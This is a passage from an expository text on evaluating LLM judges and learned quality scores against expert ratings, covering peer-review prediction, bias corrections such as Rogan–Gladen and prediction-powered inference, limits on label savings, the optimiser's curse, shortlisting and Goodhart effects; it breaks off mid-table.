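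Peer-review decisions are partly predictable from the paper alone. *PaperScorer* (Konan, Liu and Liu, 2026) trained fairly small models to predict acceptance from either a paper's text or pictures of its pages, with the authors' names removed. It tested them on equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers. For ICLR, the picture-based model was right 68.3% of the time and had an AUC of 0.736. Its score had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the reviewers' average rating. The most accurate general-purpose model, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 65.6% of the time.

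Konan and colleagues used the 2021 NeurIPS experiment to estimate the highest accuracy a predictor could reach, for comparison with the trained model's 68%. They gave each paper its own probability $p$ of acceptance. The acceptance rate puts the average of $p$ at 0.26, and the rate of disagreement puts the average of $2p(1-p)$ at 0.23. If $p$ follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, then even a predictor given every $p$ would be right only about 80% of the time on a balanced test. This estimate is rough and rests on a single experiment. A simple regression on features such as length, references and figures reached 61.1%, about seven points below the trained model.

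Its accuracy was also uneven. It did best on the papers that reviewers rated lowest and highest, and was near chance on those in the middle, where a committee could most use the help. But on the third of ICLR papers where the calibrated model was at least 70% confident, it was right nearly 80% of the time.

A balanced test also makes acceptances look easier to predict than they are at a real conference. If 310 of 1,000 submissions should be labelled "accept", the model would find about 215 of them but would also wrongly accept about 225 of the other 690. In a test at ICLR's actual acceptance rate, its "accept" predictions were right 47% of the time and its "reject" predictions 82% of the time.

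A score's correlation with individual ratings can be low because reviewers disagree with each other. Baumann and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade 60 papers from ICLR 2026, and the grades had a correlation of only 0.15 with individual human ratings. But human reviewers of the same papers correlated with each other at 0.14, so the LLMs predicted a reviewer's rating about as well as another reviewer did. The ceiling formula implies that the LLM grades had a correlation of about 0.4 with the reviewers' shared opinion. The sample is too small to be conclusive. GPT-5.1 reached 0.26 and Claude 0.12, and Claude's result could be due to chance.

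Hatzel and colleagues tested six LLMs on 984 papers. GPT-5.4's ratings had an average correlation of 0.25 with human ratings across five prompts and 0.38 with the best prompt, compared with 0.26 between humans. But the study compared each LLM rating with whichever human rating was closest, which favors the model, and choosing the best prompt after seeing the results inflates the 0.38 further. These results therefore don't show that GPT-5.4 outperformed a human reviewer.

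Some reviewing systems write comments but give no grade. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used the number of comments as the score, assuming that weaker papers attract more. The best system, OpenAIReview running on GPT-5.5, made more comments on the weaker paper in 83% of pairs (95% confidence interval 73% to 91%). However, the researchers chose papers from the top and bottom of the range by citations, conference decisions, reviewers' ratings or a combination of these. Ordinary submissions are closer in quality and harder to rank. When conference decisions alone defined quality, accuracy was 66%, with an interval from 40% to 89%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. The papers also date from 2021 and 2022, so GPT-5.5's training data may have included information about the famous ones.

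Outside machine learning, *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* (2026) compares LLM scores with results from the UK's REF. The REF has deleted its grades for individual articles, so Thelwall and Mohammadi gave each of 2,780 health and life science articles the average grade of the department that submitted it. They also compared the LLM scores with Thelwall's ratings, although he is not an expert in these fields. The LLMs read only titles and abstracts.

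Models small enough to run on an organisation's own computers did about as well as ChatGPT and Gemini, and models that reason at length before answering had no clear advantage. Asking the same question five times and averaging the answers improved the correlation in all 16 tests. The departmental average is too coarse to show how well the models judge individual articles. A model could also match it well by recognising the writing style or favourite methods of strong departments.

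### When the ratings helped make the decision

Studies often test reviewers' ratings by how well they predict acceptance. This is circular, because the people who decide have read those ratings. Baumann and colleagues compared human and AI ratings on 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers that had at least one review of each kind, identifying the AI reviews with software that flags AI-written text. Average human ratings predicted acceptance with an AUC of 0.822, and average AI ratings with an AUC of 0.710. They take this as evidence that human ratings are the better predictor.

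Human ratings predicted the decision better, but this is weak evidence that they are the better guide to merit. Reviewers had submitted both kinds as official reviews, so both could influence the decision, and area chairs may have given less weight to reviews that looked machine-written. Most papers also had more human than AI reviews, and an average of more ratings is more reliable. Among the 1,850 papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the gap was smaller, at 0.798 for human ratings and 0.751 for AI ratings.

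The same problem affects the main conclusion of *PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), which compared human reviews with those of five automated systems on 600 papers. It measured how well the reviews supported their claims, judged novelty, found flaws and helped the authors. Some systems beat the humans on individual measures. Reviewer2 found 64% of the critical flaws, compared with 31% for human reviewers, though the list of flaws came from the reviews themselves and so favoured systems that raised many points. But human reviews differed clearly between accepted and rejected papers, while only one automated system showed a significant difference on any measure. Phan and colleagues conclude that the systems apply much the same standard whatever a paper's merit. They may be right, but critical human reviews help get papers rejected, so the reviews of accepted and rejected papers would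 differ somewhat even if the criticism were mistaken.

A fairer test would use the ratings of one NeurIPS committee to predict the decisions of the other, which never saw them. Another would plant errors in papers, so that the right answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Nguyen and colleagues inserted altered equations, false claims, flawed reasoning and other errors into papers from eight fields. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 found 71.6% of them, while the same model given a single plain prompt found 59.8%. This is direct evidence that the system can find mistakes, although real mistakes may be subtler than planted ones.

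### Checks before relying on a score

A score that does well on a random test set can do poorly in use, so the most basic check is to train on earlier years and test on later ones. When Konan and colleagues trained their picture model on papers up to 2025, it was right on 68.1% of test papers from 2025 but only 62.6% of those from 2026. Part of the drop came from unusual conditions in 2026, when ICLR cut short the discussion with authors and the ratings of accepted and rejected papers were closer than before. Adding 2026 papers to the training data raised accuracy for that year to 66.5%, so a score like this needs regular retraining.

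Testing on other sources is just as important. Konan and colleagues also built a larger collection of machine-learning papers from several conferences. The model trained on ICLR found only half of the accepted papers in that collection, and a model trained on the collection did little better on ICLR. Moving the cutoff reduced one kind of error only by increasing the other, so the ranking itself had become worse. All of these papers were in machine learning, so using the score in chemistry or history would require a new test.

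Checking subgroups can reveal problems that an overall correlation hides. Hatzel and colleagues found that Qwen3.6-35B's scores had a correlation of 0.39 with human ratings across all papers, but only 0.25 among accepted papers and 0.19 among rejected ones. Much of the overall correlation came from telling accepted papers from rejected ones. To check the score for a group of authors, such as those from smaller institutions, a user can repeat the test that exposed the health algorithm and see whether experts rate that group's work the same as other work with the same score.

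On the larger collection, the picture model's accuracy was 77.5% overall and close to 90% for papers from the AAAI conference. The AAAI figure is suspiciously high, given the rough ceiling of 80%. AAAI's decisions may be unusually predictable. But the collection had no recorded rejections, so Konan and colleagues counted a paper as rejected if it used a conference's template and never appeared in its proceedings. The model may have learned to recognise something about those papers other than the conference's decision.

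Shortcuts of this kind are common. In one older dataset that Konan and colleagues examined, every accepted paper showed its authors' names and almost no rejected paper did, so a model could predict acceptance well from that difference alone. Deleting the names isn't always enough. For ICLR 2024, only the final versions of accepted papers were available. The researchers blanked out the names, but the picture model still did unusually well because the layout had shifted, so they left that year out. Length is harder to remove, since longer papers may be more thorough. A user can at least measure how well length alone predicts the label and then test the score on papers of similar length.

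General-purpose models may also have memorised the expert decisions they are tested on. GPT-5.5's training data extends past the publication of the ICLR 2025 decisions, and when given only titles, the model reported remembering the decision for 30% of that year's papers. Konan and colleagues found that it was no more accurate on those papers than on the others, so memorisation doesn't seem to explain its results, but other models and datasets need the same check.

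### Known biases of LLM judges

LLM judges tend to score papers higher than human reviewers do. In the sample of 60 ICLR papers, the average score out of 10 was 7.3 from GPT-5.1, 6.1 from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.3 from human reviewers. Telling a model to be stricter makes it reject more papers but doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. With a plain prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly identified 70% of accepted papers and 33% of rejected ones. When Konan and colleagues told it to be critical, those figures changed to 26% and 76%, and its overall accuracy stayed at about 51%. Newer models rank papers better but can still set the cutoff for acceptance in the wrong place. Claude Sonnet 4.6, working as an agent, had an AUC of 0.711 on ICLR papers but an accuracy of 61%, because it accepted too few.

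LLM reviewers can also accept authors' claims too readily. SEA-E, one of the systems in PRISM, endorsed a paper's novelty in 83% of its comments on novelty, compared with 62% for human reviewers. Writing style also affects LLM scores. Baumann and colleagues could raise them by having another LLM rewrite the paper.

Different LLMs share many of these tendencies. GPT-5.1 and Claude correlated with each other at 0.49, far more than they did with humans. Averaging several LLM judges therefore removes only the errors they don't share, so they are not equivalent to several independent experts. Averaging repeated answers from one model, as Thelwall and Mohammadi did, removes its random variation but not its biases.

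Phan and colleagues list three further biases from studies in 2023 and 2024: judges favoured answers in a particular position, longer answers and their own writing. Newer judges may not share these biases, so it is better to test for them than to assume them. A user can swap the order of two answers, pad one without adding content, or have a second model grade the first model's work. Hatzel and colleagues checked for the third bias when they had Qwen3.6-35B judge how well LLM reviews, including its own, covered the points humans had raised. It did not rate its own reviews highest, which is mildly reassuring, though only about that judge.

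The LLM judge also needs to be checked against people. Phan and colleagues asked 15 senior researchers to repeat part of the judge's work on 25 papers. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.12 for some aspects of constructiveness to 0.69 for identifying a comment's topic. They also report that the judge's scores were nearly always within one point of the researchers' scores. This is weak evidence of agreement because the scale runs from 0 to 2, so two scores differ by more than one point only when they are at opposite ends.

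### What good agreement allows

If a score passes these checks, it is reasonable to use it to rank existing items roughly as experts would, as long as the items resemble the test items and nobody wrote them with the score in mind. An editor could use it to decide which submissions to read first. But good agreement with experts on existing items doesn't show that a paper improves when a revision raises its score.

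A score's agreement with experts does not show that the experts are right. Cortes and Lawrence found no significant correlation (0.05) between reviewers' ratings and citations for 414 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2014. Among rejected papers that they could trace to a later publication, higher ratings went with more citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at spotting weak papers but poor at picking out the best ones. Citations are also a flawed measure of quality, but a score that reproduces these reviewers' ratings probably has the same weakness.

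Finally, a score can rank submissions very well and still be much too high or too low. Adding three points to every grade, roughly the gap between GPT-5.1 and the human reviewers, would not change rank correlation, pairwise accuracy or AUC. An organiser who wants to know the average quality of this year's submissions needs to estimate that gap and subtract it.

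## Correcting average scores with a small expert sample

To find out how far a score is too high or too low on average, someone has to compare it with expert labels. A few hundred labels can be enough, because the experts only have to measure the score's average error. Suppose a company wants to know what share of its chatbot's answers experts would accept. An LLM judge grades 10,000 answers as pass or fail and passes 72% of them. The company then draws another 400 answers at random from the same source and has both the judge and experts grade those:

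| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts pass | 244 | 12 | 256 |
| Experts fail | 40 | 104 | 144 |
| Total | 284 | 116 | 400 |

The experts pass 64% of the 400 answers and the judge passes 71%, so the judge is too generous by about seven percentage points.

### Why more scores don't help

The average score $\bar S$ is the average expert label $\bar Y$ plus the average error:

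$$\bar S = \bar Y + \overline{(S-Y)}.$$

Scoring more items reduces the random variation in both parts, but the average error settles at a fixed value, the bias. The usual standard error, which measures how much an estimate would vary from one sample to another, ignores this bias. It gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.711 to 0.729 for 10,000 answers, and would give 0.719 to 0.721 for a million. If experts would accept about 65% of the answers, neither interval contains the true rate, though the narrower one looks more convincing.

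*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows how often this happens with real data. The researchers used human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers, to measure how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three rivals. Two LLM judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, voted on the same pairs of answers. The researchers then built 90% intervals from the judges' votes alone, over 1,000 random splits of the data. For three of the six combinations of judge and rival, the intervals never contained the true win rate. For GPT-5.2 judging Claude against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the intervals nearly always contained it, but only because the judge's two kinds of error cancelled out.

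Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem either, because judges share many of their errors. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested a panel of 32 models on three language tasks for which many people had labelled each item. They measured how closely the panel's votes matched the spread of human opinion, then calculated how many randomly chosen human labels per item would match it equally well. The panel was equivalent to 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 human labels per item on the three tasks. They extrapolated that even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to no more than four.

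### Adjusting a pass rate for the judge's errors

One correction comes from medicine, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It uses the judge's sensitivity $q_1$, the share of truly acceptable answers that it passes, and its specificity $q_0$, the share of unacceptable answers that it fails. If the true pass rate is $\theta$, the judge's pass rate $p$ is made up of correct passes and mistaken ones:

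$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta).$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

In the example, the sensitivity is 244/256, or 0.953, and the specificity is 104/144, or 0.722. With $p = 0.72$, the estimate is $0.442/0.675$, or 0.655.

The formula for $p$ also implies that the raw pass rate is too high when the true rate is below $(1-q_0)/(2-q_0-q_1)$ and too low when it is above that, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. The threshold here is 0.86. The raw rate understates differences too. If the chatbot's true pass rate rose by ten percentage points, the judge's pass rate would rise by less than seven, even if the judge's error rates stayed the same.

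The correction works poorly when its denominator, $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, is close to zero. A judge that passes good and bad answers equally often has a denominator of exactly zero, which makes the formula useless. If the judge is only slightly better than that, the small denominator magnifies errors in the estimates. In the example the denominator is fairly large, at 0.675, but the standard error of the corrected rate is still 0.024, the same as from the 400 expert labels alone. The company would therefore have gained nothing from the other 10,000 grades.

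Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction does better than a plain average of the same number of expert labels. If the judge is equally good at recognising acceptable and unacceptable answers, it has to be right at least 85% of the time even in the easiest case, when half the answers are acceptable. If such a judge is right 90% of the time, the correction does better when the true share of acceptable answers is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met the conditions, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini did meet them on AlpacaEval, another chatbot benchmark, so the result depends on the task as well as the judge.

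When a category is rare, small errors in the estimated specificity can change the corrected share substantially. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often pairs of review comments were similar. GPT-5.4 classified 65,704 pairs, and on a calibration set of 164 pairs it had a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94. Even with these high rates, if it had labelled 5% of pairs as similar, the corrected share would be 2.2%, and one mistake more or fewer among the 94 dissimilar pairs would change that to 0.9% or 3.4%. The correction also assumes that both error rates are the same across all 65,704 pairs.

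### Prediction-powered inference

A second correction skips the error rates and measures the average error directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, call the general method prediction-powered inference, or PPI. For an average, it has three steps:

1. Average the scores of the $N$ items that no expert has read.
2. On the $n$ items with expert labels, average the difference between label and score.
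3. Add the second average to the first.

As a formula, with $S$ for scores and $Y$ for expert labels,

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(Y_j - S_j).$$

In the example this is $0.72 + (0.64 - 0.71) = 0.65$. The standard error combines the uncertainty of the two averages:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{Y-S}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_S^2}{N}}.$$

Here $\sigma_{Y-S}$ is the standard deviation of the residuals $Y-S$, and $\sigma_S$ is that of the scores. The residuals have a standard deviation of about 0.35, so the first part contributes $0.35/\sqrt{400} = 0.0175$. The second part adds very little because $N$ is large, and the total standard error is about 0.018. The expert labels have a standard deviation of 0.48, so their mean alone has a standard error of 0.024. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 0.61 to 0.69 with the judge's scores,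 compared with 0.59 to 0.69 without them. To get the same precision from experts alone, the company would need about 690 labels.

Angelopoulos and colleagues note that survey statisticians have long used this estimate for an average, which they call the difference estimator. It needs no assumption about how the score works, and it handles ratings from 1 to 10 as easily as pass or fail. A bad score widens the interval but does not make it wrong. However, the items the experts rate must be a random sample of all the items being evaluated. If experts read only answers that users had complained about, their average difference would describe only those answers. The score must also be independent of the expert labels used to correct it, so a developer who rewrites the judge's prompt until the judge agrees with the 400 labels needs new labels for the correction.

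If the score is poor enough, plain PPI is less precise than the expert labels alone. Multiplying the scores by a factor $\lambda$ in both places fixes this. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 ignores the score, and setting it to 1 gives plain PPI. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, and that the best $\lambda$ never gives a larger variance than the expert labels alone. In the example, the best $\lambda$ is about 0.73, which gives an estimate of 0.647 with a standard error of 0.017.

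Chen and colleagues proved that plain PPI is always more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, unless the judge is perfect. They also proved that, for pass/fail labels, no method of the same general kind is more precise than PPI with the best $\lambda$. On the Arena data, its 90% intervals contained the true win rate about as often as they should and were 0.27 to 0.30 wide, compared with 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen. By the textbook formula, however, the 41 to 49 human labels in each split would alone give intervals about 0.23 to 0.26 wide. So although the correction removed the bias, these judges were too weak to add useful precision.

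The one real advantage of Rogan–Gladen is that it still works when the true pass rate changes. Suppose the company improves its chatbot until experts would accept 85% of the answers, while the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The judge would also pass about 85%, because its two kinds of error would nearly cancel. Subtracting the old difference of 0.07 would then give 78%, whereas Rogan–Gladen with the old error rates would give 85%. Lee and colleagues recommend it for this reason. A fresh random sample avoids the problem, so Rogan–Gladen is mainly useful when the only expert labels are old or when someone deliberately collected more failures than usual.

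### Reusing a calibration for new systems

A company comparing many versions of a chatbot would like to collect expert labels once and use them for every version. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, developed a method for this and tested it on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts. Five systems answered every prompt: Llama 3.3 70B, a second run of the same model, the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a system that gave deliberately unhelpful answers. GPT-4.1-nano supplied the cheap scores. GPT-5 stood in for the expert and graded all of the roughly 25,000 answers, so the researchers knew the averages the method was supposed to recover. They hid most of GPT-5's grades and tried to estimate its averages from the rest.

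The method first fits a curve that converts a learned score into the expected expert grade, so that a higher score never converts into a lower grade. A version that also accounts for answer length ranked the systems better, since judges often favour long answers. The method then averages the converted scores and, as PPI does, adds the average of expert grade minus converted score on the labelled answers. To calculate the interval, it resamples the data up to 2,000 times and refits the curve each time.

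In 50 repetitions, 95% intervals from the raw scores never contained GPT-5's average. Intervals from the converted scores contained it only 15% to 52% of the time when computed the ordinary way, which treats the curve as exact, and 93% to 99% of the time with the full method. When GPT-5 had graded only 5% of the answers, uncertainty about the curve made up about 90% of the total variance, so scoring more answers with GPT-4.1-nano would hardly have helped.

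To check whether the curve carries over to a new system, Landesberg and Narayan collect some expert labels for that system and test whether the average difference between the expert grade and the converted score is zero. Three of the four new systems passed. The unhelpful one failed because its converted scores were 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. When a system fails, they advise fitting a new curve or declining to report an average.

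They suggest using 50 to 200 labels per system for the check, which is enough to catch a failure this large but could easily miss a smaller one. With 100 labels and residuals as variable as those in the chatbot example, the test would detect a bias of 0.05 only about 30% of the time. The test also checks only the average, so errors in opposite directions for different kinds of question could cancel out. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing one Rogan–Gladen calibration for several models similarly assumes that the judge makes the same errors on all of them.

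The main experiment shows that a cheap model plus a few grades from GPT-5 can recover GPT-5's average grade. It doesn't show how well the method would recover the opinion of human experts. The correction would be calculated the same way, but the savings depend on how closely the score follows the expert's grades, and two models from the same company may well agree more closely than a model and a person do.

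Landesberg and Narayan report that the method cut costs by a factor of 14, from \$55 to \$4.05, while ranking 99% of pairs of systems correctly. The \$55 is the cost of having GPT-5 grade every answer, which would have given a far more precise result. The comparison doesn't show how well the same few GPT-5 grades would have done without the cheap scores. Part of the saving came from using one system's labels for all five systems, and the reported saving doesn't include the cost of the checks.

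### How many expert labels a score can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, made the comparison at equal precision. They considered pass/fail labels and every method that is unbiased whatever errors the judge makes. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's grades and the expert labels, then even with unlimited judge grades, each expert label can do the work of at most

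$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels. The savings are small unless the correlation is very high:

| Correlation with expert labels | Most that 400 expert labels can be worth |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 427 |
| 0.50 | 533 |
| 0.71 | 807 |
| 0.90 | 2,105 |
| 0.95 | 4,103 |

The third row is the chatbot example. The first two rows are more realistic for scientific papers, because their correlations are close to GPT-5.4's average correlation with reviewers' ratings and to that of Konan and colleagues' picture-based model. Dorner and colleagues proved the limit for pass/fail labels, but the formula still gives the most that PPI can save for ratings. A conference that wanted the average rating of its submissions would therefore save few reviews by using scores like these.

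A high rate of agreement between a judge and experts doesn't guarantee that the judge will reduce the number of expert labels needed. Suppose experts accept 90% of a system's answers and a judge passes 90% at random. The two agree 82% of the time and the judge has no bias on average, but its verdicts have zero correlation with the experts', so it saves no labels.

The paper's best-known result is that if a judge agrees with the experts no more often than the system it grades gives an acceptable answer, $\rho^2$ is at most one half, and the judge's scores can at most double the effective number of expert labels. This is because the judge's mistakes are at least as common as the bad answers it is supposed to find. For example, if 95% of the system's answers are acceptable, such a judge is wrong at least 5% of the time. In nearly all their tests on a multiple-choice benchmark and a chatbot benchmark,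 Dorner and colleagues found that the judge reduced the number of expert labels needed by less than a factor of two. The exception was when leading models of the time graded a much weaker one.

The models in those tests are old, but the theorem applies to any judge and any system. Newer judges can fall well short of a doubling. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences in 68% of about 55,000 chatbot comparisons. If each side won half the time and the judge's errors were symmetrical, the correlation between its verdicts and the human ones would be about 0.37, and 400 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts would be worth at most about 460 human labels alone.

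Dorner and colleagues name several exceptions to this limit. Checking an answer can be much easier than producing it, for example when the judge has a reference solution. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, the maximum saving rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. Judges that give probabilities instead of verdicts also save somewhat more. Sampling separately from different kinds of items can help, although in their tests it rarely saved more than a factor of two at the frontier. More recently, *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* trains a classifier to predict which of the judge's verdicts will match human ones and filters the data accordingly.

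Other methods add assumptions. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds limits on the judge's error rates into the estimate. The theorem covers only methods that are unbiased whatever errors the judge makes, so a method that rules out some errors in advance can be more precise. But if the assumed limits are wrong, the estimate will be biased, and a small expert sample may not reveal the bias. Reusing labels across systems can also improve precision, with the same risk of bias if its assumptions are wrong.

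Someone planning an evaluation can start with a few dozen expert labels, estimate the standard deviation of the residuals and calculate how many more labels they need. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) provides a framework for choosing this number when combining human and LLM ratings. To estimate its pass rate to within three percentage points with 95% confidence, the company in the example would need about 570 expert labels alongside the 10,000 judge grades, or about 980 without the judge. The judge is worth using if the 410 expert labels it saves would cost more than setting it up and running it.

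## Ranking and selecting candidates by score

Correcting an average doesn't help anyone choose between items. Suppose a foundation has 100 grant proposals and money for one. The applicants wrote their proposals without knowing that an LLM judge would score them, and the foundation funds the one with the highest score. That proposal's likely quality depends on how strongly the scores correlate with quality and on the number of proposals.

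### How good the winner is

Measure both the score $S$ and the quality $Q$ in standard deviations from the pool's average, so that an average proposal has 0 on both. If the two are jointly normal (both follow bell curves and a straight line relates them) with correlation $r$, then

$$Q = rS + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,Z,$$

where $Z$ is the part of quality that the score misses. $Z$ averages zero and is independent of $S$. The foundation looks only at $S$ when it chooses, so the winner's $Z$ is still zero on average, and the winner's expected quality is

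$$E[Q_{\text{winner}}] = r\,E[\max(S_1,\dots,S_N)].$$

| Size of pool | Average score of the winner | Its expected quality if $r=0.5$ | Its expected quality if $r=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 2.01 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 2.59 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 | 3.08 |

Current scores for scientific papers reach a correlation of roughly 0.5. GPT-5.4's scores have an average correlation of 0.25 with single reviewers, which implies a correlation of about 0.5 with the reviewers' shared opinion if the ceiling formula holds.

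At a correlation of 0.5, the highest-scoring of 100 proposals is on average better than a little over 80% of the pool, but it has about an 8% chance of being below average. A perfect judge could match its expected quality by choosing from only six proposals. Choosing from 1,000 proposals instead of 100 would raise the expected quality by 0.37, as would raising the correlation to 0.65.

### The optimiser's curse

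The foundation's winner has a score of about 2.5 but a quality of about 1.25. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who pick the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment even if every estimate is unbiased. In its simplest example, three options are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has a random error with standard deviation 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. With 30 such options, the average disappointment grows to about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

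Decision-makers overestimate the chosen option less when the options' true values are further apart. If the three true values are one standard deviation of the estimation error apart, the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen option by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. At two standard deviations apart, the figures are 92% and 0.21. These results come from Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction of a mistake in their simulation, which had put the first overestimate at 0.22. A disappointing result is therefore not a sign that the choice was wrong, but anyone who budgets on the chosen option's estimate will expect too much.

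Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what one knew beforehand, using Bayes' rule. If true values have mean $m$ and variance $\sigma_\mu^2$, and an unbiased estimate $V$ has error variance $\sigma_e^2$, then with normal distributions the best guess at the true value $\mu$ is

$$E[\mu \mid V] = m + \frac{\sigma_\mu^2}{\sigma_\mu^2 + \sigma_e^2}\,(V-m).$$

The fraction equals $r^2$. At a correlation of 0.5, unbiased estimates are so noisy that the highest of 100 lies about five standard deviations of quality above the mean. Multiplying that distance by $r^2 = 0.25$ gives about 1.25 standard deviations, as before.

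This adjustment doesn't change the order of the estimates if they are all equally noisy, but it can change which candidate is chosen if some are noisier than others. A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of coins with labels that estimate their contents. One label is exact and reads 50. The other nine can be wrong by up to 19 coins in either direction, and the highest of them reads 60. Those nine boxes each hold 45 coins, so the box marked 50 is the best choice. Similarly, if an LLM judge is less reliable for proposals in an unfamiliar field, proposals in that field will get more than their share of very high scores.

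Another commenter objects that it isn't obvious what to assume about the true values beforehand. *The optimizer's curse* (2026) notes that statisticians can estimate the spread of these values from the whole pool with hierarchical Bayesian analysis, as Smith and Winkler did. For a learned quality score, a more direct solution is to convert each score into an expected expert grade, as Landesberg and Narayan do. A regression trained on expert labels does much of this shrinking automatically, but an LLM judge's raw grade may not have been shrunk at all.

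Companies that test many versions of a website face the same problem when they use one experiment both to pick the best version and to estimate its benefit. Mudd and colleagues (2025) developed a Bayesian correction that shrinks each experiment's estimate by a factor specific to that experiment. Another remedy is to gather new evidence about the winner after choosing it, because the luck that produced its high score does not affect the new evidence.

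### Why a good screening score can fail among finalists

The foundation might shortlist the ten best-scored proposals and then use the same score to rank them. The score is much less informative at this stage, because the finalists' scores are close together while the part of quality that the score misses varies as much as ever. If $u$ is the standard deviation of the finalists' scores divided by that of the whole pool, the correlation among the finalists is

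$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}.$$

If scores follow a bell curve and the finalists are the top tenth, the standard deviation of their scores is 0.41 times that of the whole pool ($u = 0.41$). A correlation of 0.5 in the whole pool therefore falls to 0.23 among the finalists, and one of 0.8 falls to 0.48. At an overall correlation of 0.5, the score would order about 67% of pairs correctly in the whole pool, but only about 57% of pairs of finalists.

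This effect, called range restriction, also makes correlations among accepted papers hard to interpret. Cortes and Lawrence found a correlation of only 0.05 between ratings and citations for accepted NeurIPS papers. If the conference had accepted the best-rated 23.5%, a correlation of 0.5 among all submissions would have fallen to about 0.27 among the accepted ones. Range restriction may therefore explain part of their result, but probably not all of it.

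### Shortlisting by score and ranking by experts

A sensible division of labour is to make the shortlist by score and have experts rank it. Suppose that four experts read each of the ten finalists and the foundation funds the one with the highest average rating. Take quality to be the opinion that the experts share, and let them agree with each other as little as reviewers for ACL Rolling Review do. If their errors are unrelated to the score's, the approximate results are:

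| How the foundation chooses from 100 proposals | Expert reviews needed | Expected quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Experts read ten random proposals | 40 | 1.2 |
| By score alone ($r=0.5$) | 0 | 1.3 |
| The score picks ten and experts rank them | 40 | 1.9 |
| Experts read all 100 | 400 | 1.9 |

The shortlist of ten avoids 90% of the reviews with almost no loss of quality, because the foundation needs only one very good proposal. The best proposal has only about an even chance of making the shortlist, but another finalist is usually nearly as good. The shortlist would need about 30 places to give the best proposal an 80% chance.

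Suppose instead that a conference wants to accept all of the 100 best papers among its 1,000 submissions, but experts read only those on the shortlist. The table shows how many of the 100 best the experts would not read.

| Length of shortlist | Missed if $r=0.5$ | Missed if $r=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 68 | 44 |
| 200 | 49 | 21 |
| 300 | 35 | 10 |
| 500 | 16 | 2 |

If scores have a correlation of 0.5 with expert judgement, even a shortlist of half the submissions leaves out about one in six of the best papers. Their authors would have good reason to complain, even if the accepted papers were excellent. An organiser can estimate how many of the best papers were actually left out by having experts read a random sample of those below the cutoff. An editor who uses the score only to decide what to read first, and eventually reads everything, avoids this problem.

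### When harder selection stops helping

The calculations so far assume bell curves, on which very large errors are extremely rare. An item can get an extreme score because it is very good, because the score overrates it, or both. On a bell curve, fewer than 1% of the values more than four standard deviations above the mean are also more than five above it. Because more extreme values of quality and error become rare so quickly, an extreme score most likely comes from some of both. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* explains that this changes when errors have a heavy tail, meaning that huge errors are rare but far more common than on a bell curve. An extreme score then most likely comes from a huge error, and the item's quality may be ordinary.

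*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that, when a score's errors are independent of quality, the effect of raising the cutoff depends on the tails of the two distributions. If the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, the average quality of items above the cutoff eventually returns to the pool's average as the cutoff rises. If the errors have a light enough tail, as on a bell curve, and quality has no upper limit, that average rises without limit.

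El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied how well the measure tracks the goal among the top-scored items, again mostly with independent errors. The result depends on both tails:

| Distribution of quality | Distribution of errors | Effect of selecting harder |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Bell curve | Quality keeps rising, though the score becomes slowly less informative at the top |
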